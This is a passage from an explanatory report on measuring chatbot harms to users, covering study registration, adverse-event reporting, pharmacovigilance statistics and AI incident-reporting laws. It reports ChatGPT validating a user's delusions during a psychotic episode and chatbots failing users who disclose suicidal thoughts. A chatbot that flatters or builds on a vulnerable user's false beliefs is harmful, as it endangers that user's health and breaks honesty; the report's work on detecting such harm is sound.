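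Researchers were already using CHART in 2026. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of vegetarian and vegan nutrition advice, reports the models, dates and location of its queries. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* limits its conclusions to the period when the researchers collected the answers.

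CHART is closer to CONSORT than to a registry, because researchers complete it when they write up the study. Readers can then see which questions the researchers asked, but not whether they dropped others after seeing the answers. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, which put 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis to five chatbots, states that the researchers did not register a protocol but fixed their criteria before scoring. They found no overall difference in safety between the chatbots, so there is little sign that they adjusted the criteria to favor one. Without a dated plan, though, readers cannot verify that the criteria came first.

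Medicine has separate guidelines for the plans and reports of AI trials. *Conversational Agents to Support Pain Management* lists SPIRIT-AI for protocols and CONSORT-AI for finished trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a similar standard for how AI developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities.

### Proposals for registering model tests

*PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) sets out a six-phase protocol for AI evaluations. A team decides what it wants to learn, chooses its methods and analysis, and files the plan in a time-stamped archive before collecting the main data. At the end, it adds the results and explains any departures from the plan. The protocol is meant mainly for small and medium-sized teams without established procedures. The companies with the most users probably have procedures but don't publish them.

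Under Vaccaro's template, researchers give more detail about the model, including its exact version, its settings and the full text of every prompt. If another model grades the answers, they name it and include its instructions. They decide in advance what to do when a model refuses to answer, because retrying until it answers could change the result. If they plan to test five models, they must report all five.

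Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubt that registration is useful when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that cheap experiments need registration more, because researchers can try hundreds of versions and publish one. She is right about the danger, but the low cost also makes registration easy to evade. A company could run a test privately, register it and then run it again. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests and confirm that they have not begun collecting data, but this still depends on their honesty.

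Registration is more convincing for counts of real users, because researchers who register a study in December cannot already know how many people will show signs of crisis in February.

### An example for a quarterly harm report

A company could file something like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Filed | 15 December 2026 |
| Period | 13 weeks, from 4 January to 4 April 2027 |
| Population | All adult accounts that send at least one message in a given week |
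| Primary outcome | Users per 10,000 who state a plan or intention to kill themselves, averaged over the 13 weeks |
| Measurement | Taxonomy 3.1 and classifier 7, at a threshold of 0.8. Clinicians review random samples of 1,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged users, and the company corrects the rate for errors |
| Secondary outcome | Undesired responses per 10,000 replies to the flagged users, as rated by clinicians who do not know which model wrote them |
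| Comparison | The previous 13 weeks, with the same taxonomy, classifier and threshold |
| Earlier tests | The company tried four thresholds on data from October and chose the one that agreed best with clinicians |
| If the model changes | Publish the full quarter and separate results for each version |
| If the taxonomy changes | Apply both versions to the same four weeks and publish both rates |
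| Limits | There is no group without the chatbot, so the report will not claim that the chatbot caused or prevented crises |
| Results | Public by 31 May 2027, whatever they show |

If the report appears in May with a headline about a 30% fall in undesired responses and the rate of suicidal planning in an appendix, a journalist with the registration could see within minutes that the company had named suicidal planning as the primary outcome and undesired responses as a secondary one.

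### Objections from companies

A company can commit to a plan even though its chatbot may change several times in a quarter. The registration can include rules for foreseeable changes, as the example does for a new model, and the company can file a dated amendment for unforeseeable ones. It shouldn't restart the count whenever a new version appears, because that would let it discard a month with bad results.

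Much useful work is exploratory. Sharma and colleagues looked for patterns over time and found that risky Claude conversations became more common around June 2025. Researchers shouldn't ignore such a finding just because nobody predicted it. They can publish it as exploratory and register a follow-up on new data. A company that notices harm rising should act before the follow-up is finished.

Trade secrets are a more serious worry. A detailed plan could tell competitors about an unreleased product, and publishing the test questions would let developers train a model to pass them. In medicine, the US registry lets makers of medical devices keep a registration in a "lock box" until the device is approved, but ICMJE considers a locked registration inadequate. A reasonable compromise for AI would be to publish the outcomes, population and deadline immediately and seal the rest. The company could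 post a cryptographic hash of the sealed file, which is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. It could then release the file with the results. It could let an independent auditor read the test questions instead of ever publishing them.

A company could also register 20 studies and publicise one. If each tests a useless safeguard on a single outcome, the chance that at least one shows a significant benefit is again about 40%, and every study would match its registration. To guard against this, a registry needs a public list of each company's studies and a date by which each must report. Medicine's record suggests that companies would miss many deadlines unless someone enforced them. But even without enforcement, a reader who saw one success and 19 overdue studies would have good reason to doubt the success.

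## Collecting and interpreting adverse-event reports

A company might register suicidal planning as the main outcome of a study of its chatbot. If the chatbot also persuades some users to stop taking their medication, the company will find out only if somebody notices and reports it. Medicine relies on adverse-event reports, both from trials and from the public, to catch harms like this.

### Inside a trial

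Suppose researchers give 500 people a therapy chatbot and 500 others a self-help booklet for three months. They could wait for participants to email them about adverse events (passive collection), or ask everyone each fortnight, using a checklist covering sleep, self-harm and hospital visits (active collection). Both groups need the same method, because people report more events when they are asked more often. Munir, Dallison and colleagues (2026), in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, found that studies of young people detected adverse events through worsening questionnaire scores, measures of suicidal thoughts, participants' own accounts and reports from parents.

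Researchers then classify each event in four ways:

- Severity is how intense the event was. Cancer trials, for example, use grades from 1 (mild) to 5 (death).
- Seriousness depends on the consequences, such as death, a threat to life, a hospital stay or lasting disability. A severe migraine may not be serious in this sense, while a short psychiatric admission always is.
- Expectedness is whether the event was already a known risk.
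- Relatedness is whether the treatment probably caused the event.

The hardest judgement is whether an event is related to the tool or the trial. *Adverse Events Reporting in Digital Interventions Evaluations for Psychosis* collected 593 reports from 18 evaluations of digital tools. The researchers who shared the reports had classed only 29 events (4.9%) as related, and 27% of the studies lacked this judgement for at least some events.

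Trials can avoid relying on researchers' judgements about whether each event was related to the intervention by comparing all events in the two groups. If 15 chatbot users and 5 booklet readers were admitted to hospital, the chatbot might account for about 10 admissions, even if the researchers had judged only one to be related. A report that listed only "related" events would hide most of the difference.

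*The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* describes a trial comparing supportive therapy with an internet therapy for people preoccupied with flaws in their appearance. Mild adverse events, mainly anxiety and low wellbeing, affected 32% of the internet therapy group and 13% of the supportive therapy group. The number needed to harm was therefore about 5. This is less alarming than it seems, because the internet therapy deliberately makes people face situations they fear, and the problems passed within three months for all but four participants.

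### How often trials record adverse events

Most trials of psychological treatments don't give readers enough information to make this comparison. *Reporting of harms in randomized controlled trials of psychological interventions* (Jonsson, Alaie and colleagues, 2014) examined 132 trials. Only 28 indicated that anyone had monitored harms, according to the National Elf Service, a website that summarises mental health research.

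Later reviews looked at digital treatments. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) covered mental health apps. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2023) compared trials' published plans with their results. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed chatbots built on the same kind of AI as ChatGPT.

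| Review | What it covered | How many recorded adverse events |
|---|---|---|
| Jonsson and colleagues | 132 trials of psychological treatments | 28 (21%) monitored harms |
| *Systematic review and meta-analysis* | 171 trials of mental health apps | 55 (32%) reported on adverse events |
| Gómez Bergin and colleagues | 23 trials of digital treatments | 16 (70%) mentioned adverse events; 6 (26%) reported any |
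| Munir and colleagues | 37 studies of digital self-help for young people | 12 (32%) described how they assessed adverse events; 8 (22%) reported them as an outcome |
| Olisaeloka and colleagues | 21 studies of generative AI chatbots | 2 (10%) had formal monitoring |

The reviews used different criteria, so the table can't show whether reporting is improving.

One reason for the gaps is that digital treatments often involve no staff who might notice a problem. Gómez Bergin and colleagues found a statement on adverse events in 9 of 11 trials with human support, but in only 6 of 12 with remote support or none. They also found that in trials that reported no adverse events, some participants had dropped out for reasons that could have counted as adverse events. Someone who quits because an app makes them feel worse can easily be recorded only as a dropout.

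Results from the app trials that reported data on harm are fairly reassuring. About 6.7% of app users got worse, but their odds of getting worse were no higher than in the control groups (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.01).

Researchers haven't agreed on what counts as an adverse event for AI chatbots. None of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed defined the term. In a trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, staff stepped in 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, and Olisaeloka and colleagues describe these as adverse events. But *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* states that no adverse events were noted in the same trial. Both descriptions are defensible, since bad advice that staff correct in time is a chatbot error but may not harm anyone. Trials should publish separate counts of chatbot errors and of bad things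 that happened to people.

A trial may also report zero adverse events because it excluded people at high risk. Five of the 21 studies excluded people with suicidal thoughts, and the Therabot trial also excluded people with severe depression, mania or psychosis.

### From one report to a warning

Outside trials, medicine depends on spontaneous reports of adverse events. Suppose that in February 2021 a 24-year-old American man has chest pain three days after a COVID-19 vaccination, and a hospital diagnoses myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. His doctor reports the case to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two federal health agencies run. VAERS combines voluntary reports from patients with mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, 2025).

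The form has fields for the patient's age and sex, the vaccine, the dates, the symptoms and the outcome. Staff translate the doctor's description into standard terms so that a search for myocarditis will find the report. Because this patient was in hospital, they also ask for his medical records.

A single report of myocarditis in a young man after COVID-19 vaccination can't show that the vaccine caused it, since young men sometimes get myocarditis anyway. But analysts look for events that are reported more often than expected, and in early 2021 doctors were also publishing case studies of myocarditis after vaccination. Together, the reports and case studies made a *signal*, which is a reason to suspect that a product causes an event and to investigate further. Researchers then compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk. In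 June 2021 the FDA added a warning to the vaccines' fact sheets. Federal advisers still recommended vaccination because they judged that its benefits outweighed the risk.

In the United States, adverse events involving AI products that count as medical devices are reported to MAUDE, a public FDA database. Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* that manufacturers, importers and hospitals must submit reports, and that patients and doctors can report voluntarily. They found no reporting process designed specifically for AI devices.

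A general chatbot isn't a medical device, so a doctor whose patient has a delusion that ChatGPT encouraged has no adverse-event form to fill in. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026) calls for a public register where health professionals, users and relatives could report such cases.

### Why reports don't give a rate

Such a register would reveal new kinds of harm, but it couldn't show how common they are, because most people who are harmed never report it. Kale and colleagues list several reasons people don't report harm from medical devices, including that they don't connect the event with the device or don't know how to report it. Under-reporting could be even worse for chatbots. A man who believes that ChatGPT has revealed a secret mission to him doesn't think he has been harmed, and his family may not know about the conversations.

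The share of cases that people report can also change quickly. If a chatbot contributes to 1,000 hospital admissions a month and people report 1% of them, the register receives 10 reports a month. If a documentary about chatbots then raises that share to 8%, the register receives 80, although the chatbot is no more dangerous than before.

News reports of adverse events can be selective. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) analyses 71 news articles about 36 cases. Among the articles with enough detail to classify, 57% were about a suicide, and only one of 61 drew on police or medical records. The outcome was fatal in 19 of 21 articles about minors, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. This difference is probably due more to which stories editors publish than to how chatbots affect children.

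ChatGPT featured in 51 of the 71 articles and Character.AI in 10, but ChatGPT has far more users, so these counts don't show which product is more likely to cause harm. The articles covered each case about twice on average, so the number of articles overstates the number of cases. A register would have the same duplication whenever a patient, a doctor and a company all reported one event.

A denominator helps only partly in interpreting report counts. Health agencies know roughly how many vaccine doses people have received, so they can calculate reports per million doses. If they expected 2 cases of myocarditis per million doses and received 40 genuine reports per million, they would have good reason to worry, because under-reporting can only have made the figure too low. A low figure is much less informative, because under-reporting could explain it. Eighty reports about a chatbot with 800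 million users would be one per 10 million, and a company that published this as the risk to users would seriously mislead them.

### The proportional reporting ratio

When nobody knows the denominator, analysts can compare reports with other reports. Suppose a register has received 200 reports about companion apps and 1,200 about other chatbots:

| | Mention delusions | Mention only other harms | Total |
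|---|---|---|---|
| Companion apps | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Other chatbots | 60 | 1,140 | 1,200 |

Delusions feature in 15% of the reports about companion apps and 5% of the rest. Dividing the first share by the second gives the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR):

PRR = (30 ÷ 200) ÷ (60 ÷ 1,200) = 0.15 ÷ 0.05 = 3

The 95% confidence interval is about 2.0 to 4.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Analysts often look more closely when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases and a statistical test suggests that the result isn't due to chance alone. This example easily meets all three criteria, so someone should read the 30 reports, remove duplicates and check whether each person's delusions began before they used the app.

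Companion apps have 30 delusion reports and other chatbots have 60. If the two groups had equal numbers of users, companion apps would have half as many delusion reports per user, so the ratio doesn't mean that companion apps triple the risk of delusions.

The ratio also depends on what else people report. If companion apps received another 400 complaints about sexual content, delusions would feature in 30 of 600 reports, or 5%, and the ratio would fall to 1 even though the number of delusions had not fallen. An app that tripled every kind of harm could also have a ratio of 1. Publicity can raise the ratio. If a news story about delusions prompted 30 more such reports about companion apps, the ratio would rise to 5.2.

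### Causality scales and a chatbot case

Analysts can use a standard scale to judge whether a drug caused a reported event. The WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization and its monitoring centre in Uppsala, has categories that include "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely". To rate a case "probable", an assessor needs evidence that the event happened at a plausible time after the patient took the drug, that the patient improved after stopping it, and that no other cause is likely. If a disease or another drug could also explain the event, the case is usually only "possible".

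The Naranjo scale scores similar considerations with ten questions. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that shows how these questions apply to a chatbot. Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis, took a stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using ChatGPT, partly to find out whether her dead brother had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned that it could never replace him, but after another sleepless night of conversation, it told her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with her brother.

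Her delusions cleared up and she went home after seven days. Three months later, after she had gone back to using ChatGPT, the delusions returned. The table shows two scores for her history, a generous one based on literal answers to each question and a cautious one with no points where something else changed at the same time.

| Question | Evidence | Generous | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the event follow the exposure? | The delusions took hold during long conversations | +2 | +2 |
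| Did it improve after the exposure stopped? | It improved in hospital, but doctors also gave her antipsychotics and stopped the stimulant | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return when the exposure restarted? | It did, but she was also off the antipsychotic, back on the stimulant and short of sleep | +2 | 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | The stimulant, lack of sleep or a mood disorder | −1 | −1 |
| Did objective evidence confirm it? | Hospital staff saw her symptoms | +1 | +1 |
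| Total | | 5, "probable" | 2, "possible" |

The other five questions add nothing here. They cover earlier conclusive reports, the effect of a placebo, the level of the drug in the blood, changes in dose, and past reactions to similar products.

ChatGPT's generous score looks less convincing if you ask the same questions about her stimulant, which scores one point higher, at 6, because doctors already know that stimulants can cause psychosis. Both would probably rate as "possible" on the WHO-UMC system.

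Stopping and restarting are also less informative for a chatbot than for a drug. A drug leaves the body within hours or days, but a person can keep a belief for months after closing the app, so a lack of improvement doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause. After a suicide, neither test is possible. When Ms A resumed using ChatGPT, it had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", so her exposure wasn't the same. Sending a patient back to a chatbot to see whether the psychosis returned would be indefensible.

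But chatbot cases have a big advantage over drug cases because they leave a transcript. Doctors rarely have a minute-by-minute record of a drug's effects, whereas Pierre and colleagues could read what ChatGPT wrote as the delusion developed. They concluded that ChatGPT had clearly helped the first delusions to form, but that the second episode arose largely without its encouragement. The relapse adds two points on the Naranjo scale, but the transcript makes it weaker evidence against ChatGPT. An adapted scale should include questions about who first raised the false belief and whether the chatbot challenged it or built on it.

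Until someone has made that assessment, the report should use neutral wording. *Digital Adverse Events* objects to the label "AI-induced psychosis" because it implies a cause that the evidence doesn't support. "Psychosis during chatbot use" would be more accurate.

### Finding which groups report too often

Dai and colleagues use reports to find out whether a product harms some groups more than others. They compare a group's share of the reports with its share of the people exposed. If teenagers make up 10% of a chatbot's users but 25% of the reports about delusions, teenagers are over-represented by a factor of 2.5.

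This could mean that teenagers are at greater risk, or that they and their parents are quicker to complain. Dai and colleagues deal with this by assuming a limit on the difference in reporting:

Group's risk ÷ average risk ≥ over-representation ÷ largest plausible difference in reporting

If teenagers' cases are at most 1.5 times as likely as the average case to lead to a report, their risk is at least 2.5 ÷ 1.5, or 1.7 times the average. If their cases could be three times as likely to lead to one, their risk could be as low as 0.8 times the average, and the reports don't show that teenagers are at greater risk. Deciding which assumption is right requires evidence other than the reports.

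The method also has to account for repeated checking. An analyst who tests 20 groups after every new report will eventually get a false alarm by chance. One of the tests Dai and colleagues propose prevents this by treating each report as a bet.

Suppose you want an alarm only if teenagers' share of reports is above 20%, which is double their 10% share of users. You start with an imaginary £1 and bet on whether each report is about a teenager. Each report about a teenager multiplies your money by 1.4, and every other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the true share is exactly 20%, you break even on average, because (0.2 × 1.4) + (0.8 × 0.9) = 1. The chance of ever reaching £200 is then at most 1 in 200. If you run the same test on 20 groups and raise an alarm only at £200, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long you continue. If half of the reports are about teenagers, you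 would typically reach £200 after about 46 reports. The actual test also adjusts the size of the bet based on the reports so far.

Dai and colleagues applied this test and two simpler, count-based tests to the real sequence of myocarditis reports in VAERS. They divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex and looked for groups with more than double their expected share of the reports.

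| Test | Flagged men aged 18–29 after | Flagged males aged 12–17 after |
|---|---|---|
| Count, with an approximate guarantee against false alarms | 34 reports (22 February 2021) | 256 reports (10 May) |
| Count, with a strict guarantee | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |
| Betting | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |

All three tests flagged young men at least two months before the FDA's warning in June. The younger group was flagged later, partly because regulators didn't authorise the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May.

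The researchers knew in advance to look for myocarditis, but a health agency would have to watch many conditions at once. With 200 conditions, the betting test would need only about twice as many reports to give the same protection against false alarms.

In a second, harder experiment, Dai and colleagues took 2019 data on about 183,000 mortgage applicants at three large American lenders and simulated complaints from people the lenders had turned down. They wanted to detect one harm, the refusal of a loan to someone with healthy finances, and they divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age.

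With a threshold of 1.2 times a group's expected share, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 403 to 638 complaints, depending on who complained. The groups it flagged had 1.65 to 1.70 times the average risk. Raising the threshold to 1.8 increased the wait to about 4,600 to 16,400 complaints. The approximate count test was faster but less reliable. In one simulation, where applicants with the worst finances complained most, the groups it flagged had only 1.05 times the average risk.

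To use this method, a chatbot register would need individual reports about one product, whereas most AI incident databases catalogue separate accidents. The company would also need to publish the age and sex breakdown of its users, at least as percentages.

A more basic problem is that the method compares each group with the average user, not with similar people who don't use the product. Psychosis often begins in the late teens and twenties, so young adults would be over-represented among reports of psychosis even if the chatbot had no effect. Analysts could correct for this by comparing each group's share of the reports with the share of cases it would be expected to have anyway. If people aged 18 to 29 were 30% of users but background rates suggested they would have 55% of new psychosis cases, the test should compare their share of the reports with 55%.

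## AI incident databases and legal duties to report

Chatbots have no equivalent of VAERS, the American register of suspected harm from vaccines. Researchers rely mostly on databases of news stories to learn what has gone wrong. A few laws now require companies to report certain incidents to governments, but these laws don't cover most harm to individual chatbot users.

### Databases of incidents

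The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case, usually by sending in a news article. Editors check that each submission describes a specific incident and merge reports of the same event. An allegation is enough for inclusion, so an entry isn't proof that the AI caused the harm.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the database, based on 5,866 submissions. 123 named contributors sent in 84% of the submissions. Most of them submit stories they happen to come across, so the database partly reflects what a small group of people read.

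The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It lists 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. Software gathers the news stories, and a language model classifies each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. The system groups articles only if they appear within about four days of each other, so a death in March and the family's lawsuit in September may be listed as two incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of self-harm involving chatbots and found 77 entries for 2025, but three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

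The Human Line Project, a support group that Etienne Brisson founded in Canada in 2025, collects accounts directly from people who believe that a chatbot harmed them or a relative, so it can learn of cases that no journalist has covered. But it hears only from people who have recognised the problem, found the group and decided to get in touch. People who are still deluded are unlikely to contact it, and people whom a chatbot helped, such as a woman whom ChatGPT talked out of suicide, have no reason to.

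A case must pass through six stages to appear in a news-based database. Someone must notice the harm, connect it with AI, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it as relevant. If half of the cases that reached each stage passed it, fewer than 2% of all cases would enter the database. If that share rose to 60% at every stage, nearly 5% would, and the number of entries would triple without any increase in harm.

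This makes trends in the databases hard to interpret. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that entries in the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. It is also hard to compare companies using the entries, because more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer.

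AI incident databases are most useful for learning what kinds of harm occur and for reading about individual cases in detail. They can also give a minimum count if somebody checks the entries by hand.

### What the laws require

| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Can harm to one user count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights, involving a "high-risk" system | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | Yes, if it is serious and the system is high-risk |
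| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The same kinds of incident, involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, if it is serious |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, and certain security breaches and losses of control over a model | California's Office of Emergency Services | Rarely |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Broadly the same as SB 53 | State authorities | Rarely |
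| California's SB 243 | No single event; companies file yearly totals, starting in July 2027 | California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes the data | Only as part of a total |
| Virginia's SB 796 (not passed) | Death, a suicide attempt, severe injury or a psychiatric emergency linked to a chatbot | The state's attorney general | Yes |

None of these laws would require a report if someone stopped taking their medication on a chatbot's advice and spent a miserable week at home.

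### The EU's AI Act

Article 73 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the national authorities that supervise products on the market, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Companies usually have 15 days after learning of an incident, or 10 days if someone has died. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* summarises the draft guidance on which harms qualify. One person's death is enough, but the system must be high-risk, a category that includes AI for hiring, education, credit checks and law enforcement. A general chatbot that a teenager confides in would not normally count as high-risk.

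It is hard to tell whether Article 73 already applies. In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. *Article 113* of the amended Act keeps 2 August 2026 as the general start date, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the duty to report serious incidents as in force from that day. But the Omnibus itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems. That part will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

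Until those dates, Article 73 seems to cover few systems, if any, so the Omnibus has probably delayed the duty in practice, although it did not change the article's own start date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems on the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if they are substantially modified afterwards.

The Omnibus did not delay Article 55, according to the National Law Review, so the reporting duties for the largest general-purpose models continue as planned. These duties have applied since August 2025 and are more relevant to chatbots, because they cover the models behind products such as ChatGPT. A single suicide could be reportable if the model directly or indirectly led to it. But the company is the first to judge whether it did, usually without the user's medical history, and has an obvious incentive to decide that it didn't.

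The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks among the aims of Article 73. To detect a pattern, somebody has to see the reports together. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the two articles go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them. The Omnibus partly fixes this. If the same company makes both the model and a high-risk system built on it, its reports will generally go to the AI Office, which will forward the information to the national authority.

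Researchers outside government may still have no access to the reports. During the consultation on the guidance, civil society groups asked for aggregated reports to be made public, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications.

### American state laws

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sixty suicides linked to one chatbot over a year would probably not qualify, because they are separate events. A single death can count if it results from a developer losing control of a model or from someone stealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's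 RAISE Act gives them 72 hours.

These laws were written for problems such as a developer losing control of a model, which the developer should report to the government even if nobody was hurt. Psychiatrists worry that chatbots are driving people to self-harm, and a health agency that wanted to know whether this was happening would learn almost nothing from the reports.

SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to report how many times in the past year they referred a user to a crisis service, and to describe how they detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts. The law bars them from including personal information in these reports.

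The count of referrals will be hard to interpret. If a company reports 50,000 referrals, it may have many suicidal users, a very sensitive detection system, or a few thousand users who each saw the message repeatedly. A company that improved its detection could look more dangerous because it would report more referrals. The state could make the figure much more useful by also asking for the number of different people referred, the total number of users, and the detection system's error rates.

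JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, found that 16 states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026. Several states modelled their proposals on SB 243, and common provisions include annual reports on safety measures and adverse incidents. JCOTS warns that the long lists of exemptions in such laws may exclude mainstream chatbots. It also notes that the state attorneys general who must enforce the laws are often short of staff and money.

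Virginia's SB 796 came closest to medicine's approach. It would have covered chatbot operators with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide and given them 15 days to report a known incident, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation for each day of non-compliance. A rival bill in the state's lower house, HB 635, would have made companies publish an anonymised catalogue of incidents and quarterly figures. Legislators sent both bills for study to the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which recommended new legislation under which companies would report adverse incidents to the state's health agencies.

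### Designing a reporting system

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) lists six things that any reporting system must specify. The right-hand column below shows how a legislature might specify them for chatbots.

| Element | An invented rule for chatbots |
|---|---|
| Reportable events | Companies must report deaths, suicide attempts and psychiatric admissions. Anyone may report other harms |
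| Information and process | An online form asks for the date, the person's age group, the model version, the amount of use and what happened |
| Who reports | Developers must. Users, relatives and doctors may |
| Timeline | 15 days after the company learns of the event |
| Information sharing | A health agency receives the full report and publishes an anonymised version |
| Penalties and protections | The agency can fine companies that hide events, and protects people who report in good faith |

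Gailmard and colleagues recommend that mandatory reporting initially cover only severe, narrowly defined events, with voluntary reporting for less severe harms. Companies would have to report because they know most about their systems and have reasons to keep quiet. Users and businesses that build on the models would report voluntarily, which should reveal harms the developer has not noticed. The government could widen the mandatory list later, as California has done by repeatedly amending its data breach law.

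They base these recommendations on studies of existing systems in health, transport and computer security, and compare 11 of them. The FDA's drug system has a similar split, with reporting mandatory for manufacturers and voluntary for doctors and patients. To encourage reporting in aviation, a confidential scheme lets pilots tell NASA about their own mistakes and shields them from some penalties, including suspension of their licence.

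Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that a reporting system works only if people can recognise a reportable event. Unlike chatbot users, pilots are a fairly small, trained group who know what a near miss looks like. Gailmard and colleagues also acknowledge that reports alone can't give a rate. A duty to report harmful events should therefore come with a duty to report the number of users, by age group and model version.

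The proposal leaves open whether one user's injury is severe enough for the mandatory list. Gailmard and colleagues suggest starting with events such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by AI systems and security breaches. Starting there could lead to a law like SB 53. But they also describe how the FDA classifies adverse events by consequences such as death or permanent incapacity, and by that standard a single suicide attempt should be on the list.

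### Estimating chatbot failures without a register

Mengesha and colleagues used only public data to try to find out whether chatbots are becoming more dangerous. They begin with a question that specifies the people or conversations at risk, the exposure, the harmful event and the period. In their main example, the exposure is a conversation in which an American user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is a chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them, and they compare 2024 with 2025.

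| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated failures by chatbots | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Failures per 100 such conversations | 60 | 33 |

A raw count of database entries is a poor guide because the entries cover different kinds of things. Both entries for 2024 describe a person who died by suicide. Of the 12 for 2025, only six describe individual cases, three are safety tests, and three are broader stories, including one about OpenAI's figures on suicidal users. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate how many harmful events each entry represented. The estimated total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two of the broader stories.

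They therefore estimated exposure and failures separately. They first estimated how many Americans use any chatbot in a given week, from ChatGPT's user numbers, the share of its users who are American and its share of web traffic to chatbots. This gave about 34 million people in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then assumed that 0.15% of these people had a relevant conversation each week, using OpenAI's figure for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

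To estimate failures, they used OpenAI's test results for the default version of ChatGPT at the time. They assumed that chatbots failed in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, in 20% during August and September, and in 8% from October. The totals in the table are the sums of the monthly estimates.

Failures per conversation fell by 44%, while total failures rose by two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful.

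### How far to trust the estimate

The most important assumption is that OpenAI's test scores represent ordinary conversations with every chatbot. The test conversations were unusually hard, so 60% is probably much too high for ordinary use. If all the true failure rates were a tenth as high, there would have been 240,000 failures in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, but failures per conversation would still have fallen by 44%.

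The 44% fall in failures per conversation would be too large if the tests exaggerated how much ChatGPT improved. A drop from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%, but clinicians who compared the October 2025 model with GPT-4o found a reduction of only 52%. If the failure rate had been 52% lower from August onwards, at 29% rather than 60%, there would have been roughly 5.2 million failures in 2025. Failures per conversation would then have fallen by about 29% instead of 44%.

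The estimates of user numbers do little to support the finding that chatbots became safer, because each year's rate of failures per conversation is an average of the assumed failure rates, with more weight on months with more users. If OpenAI's test scores are misleading, better data on user numbers will not correct the result.

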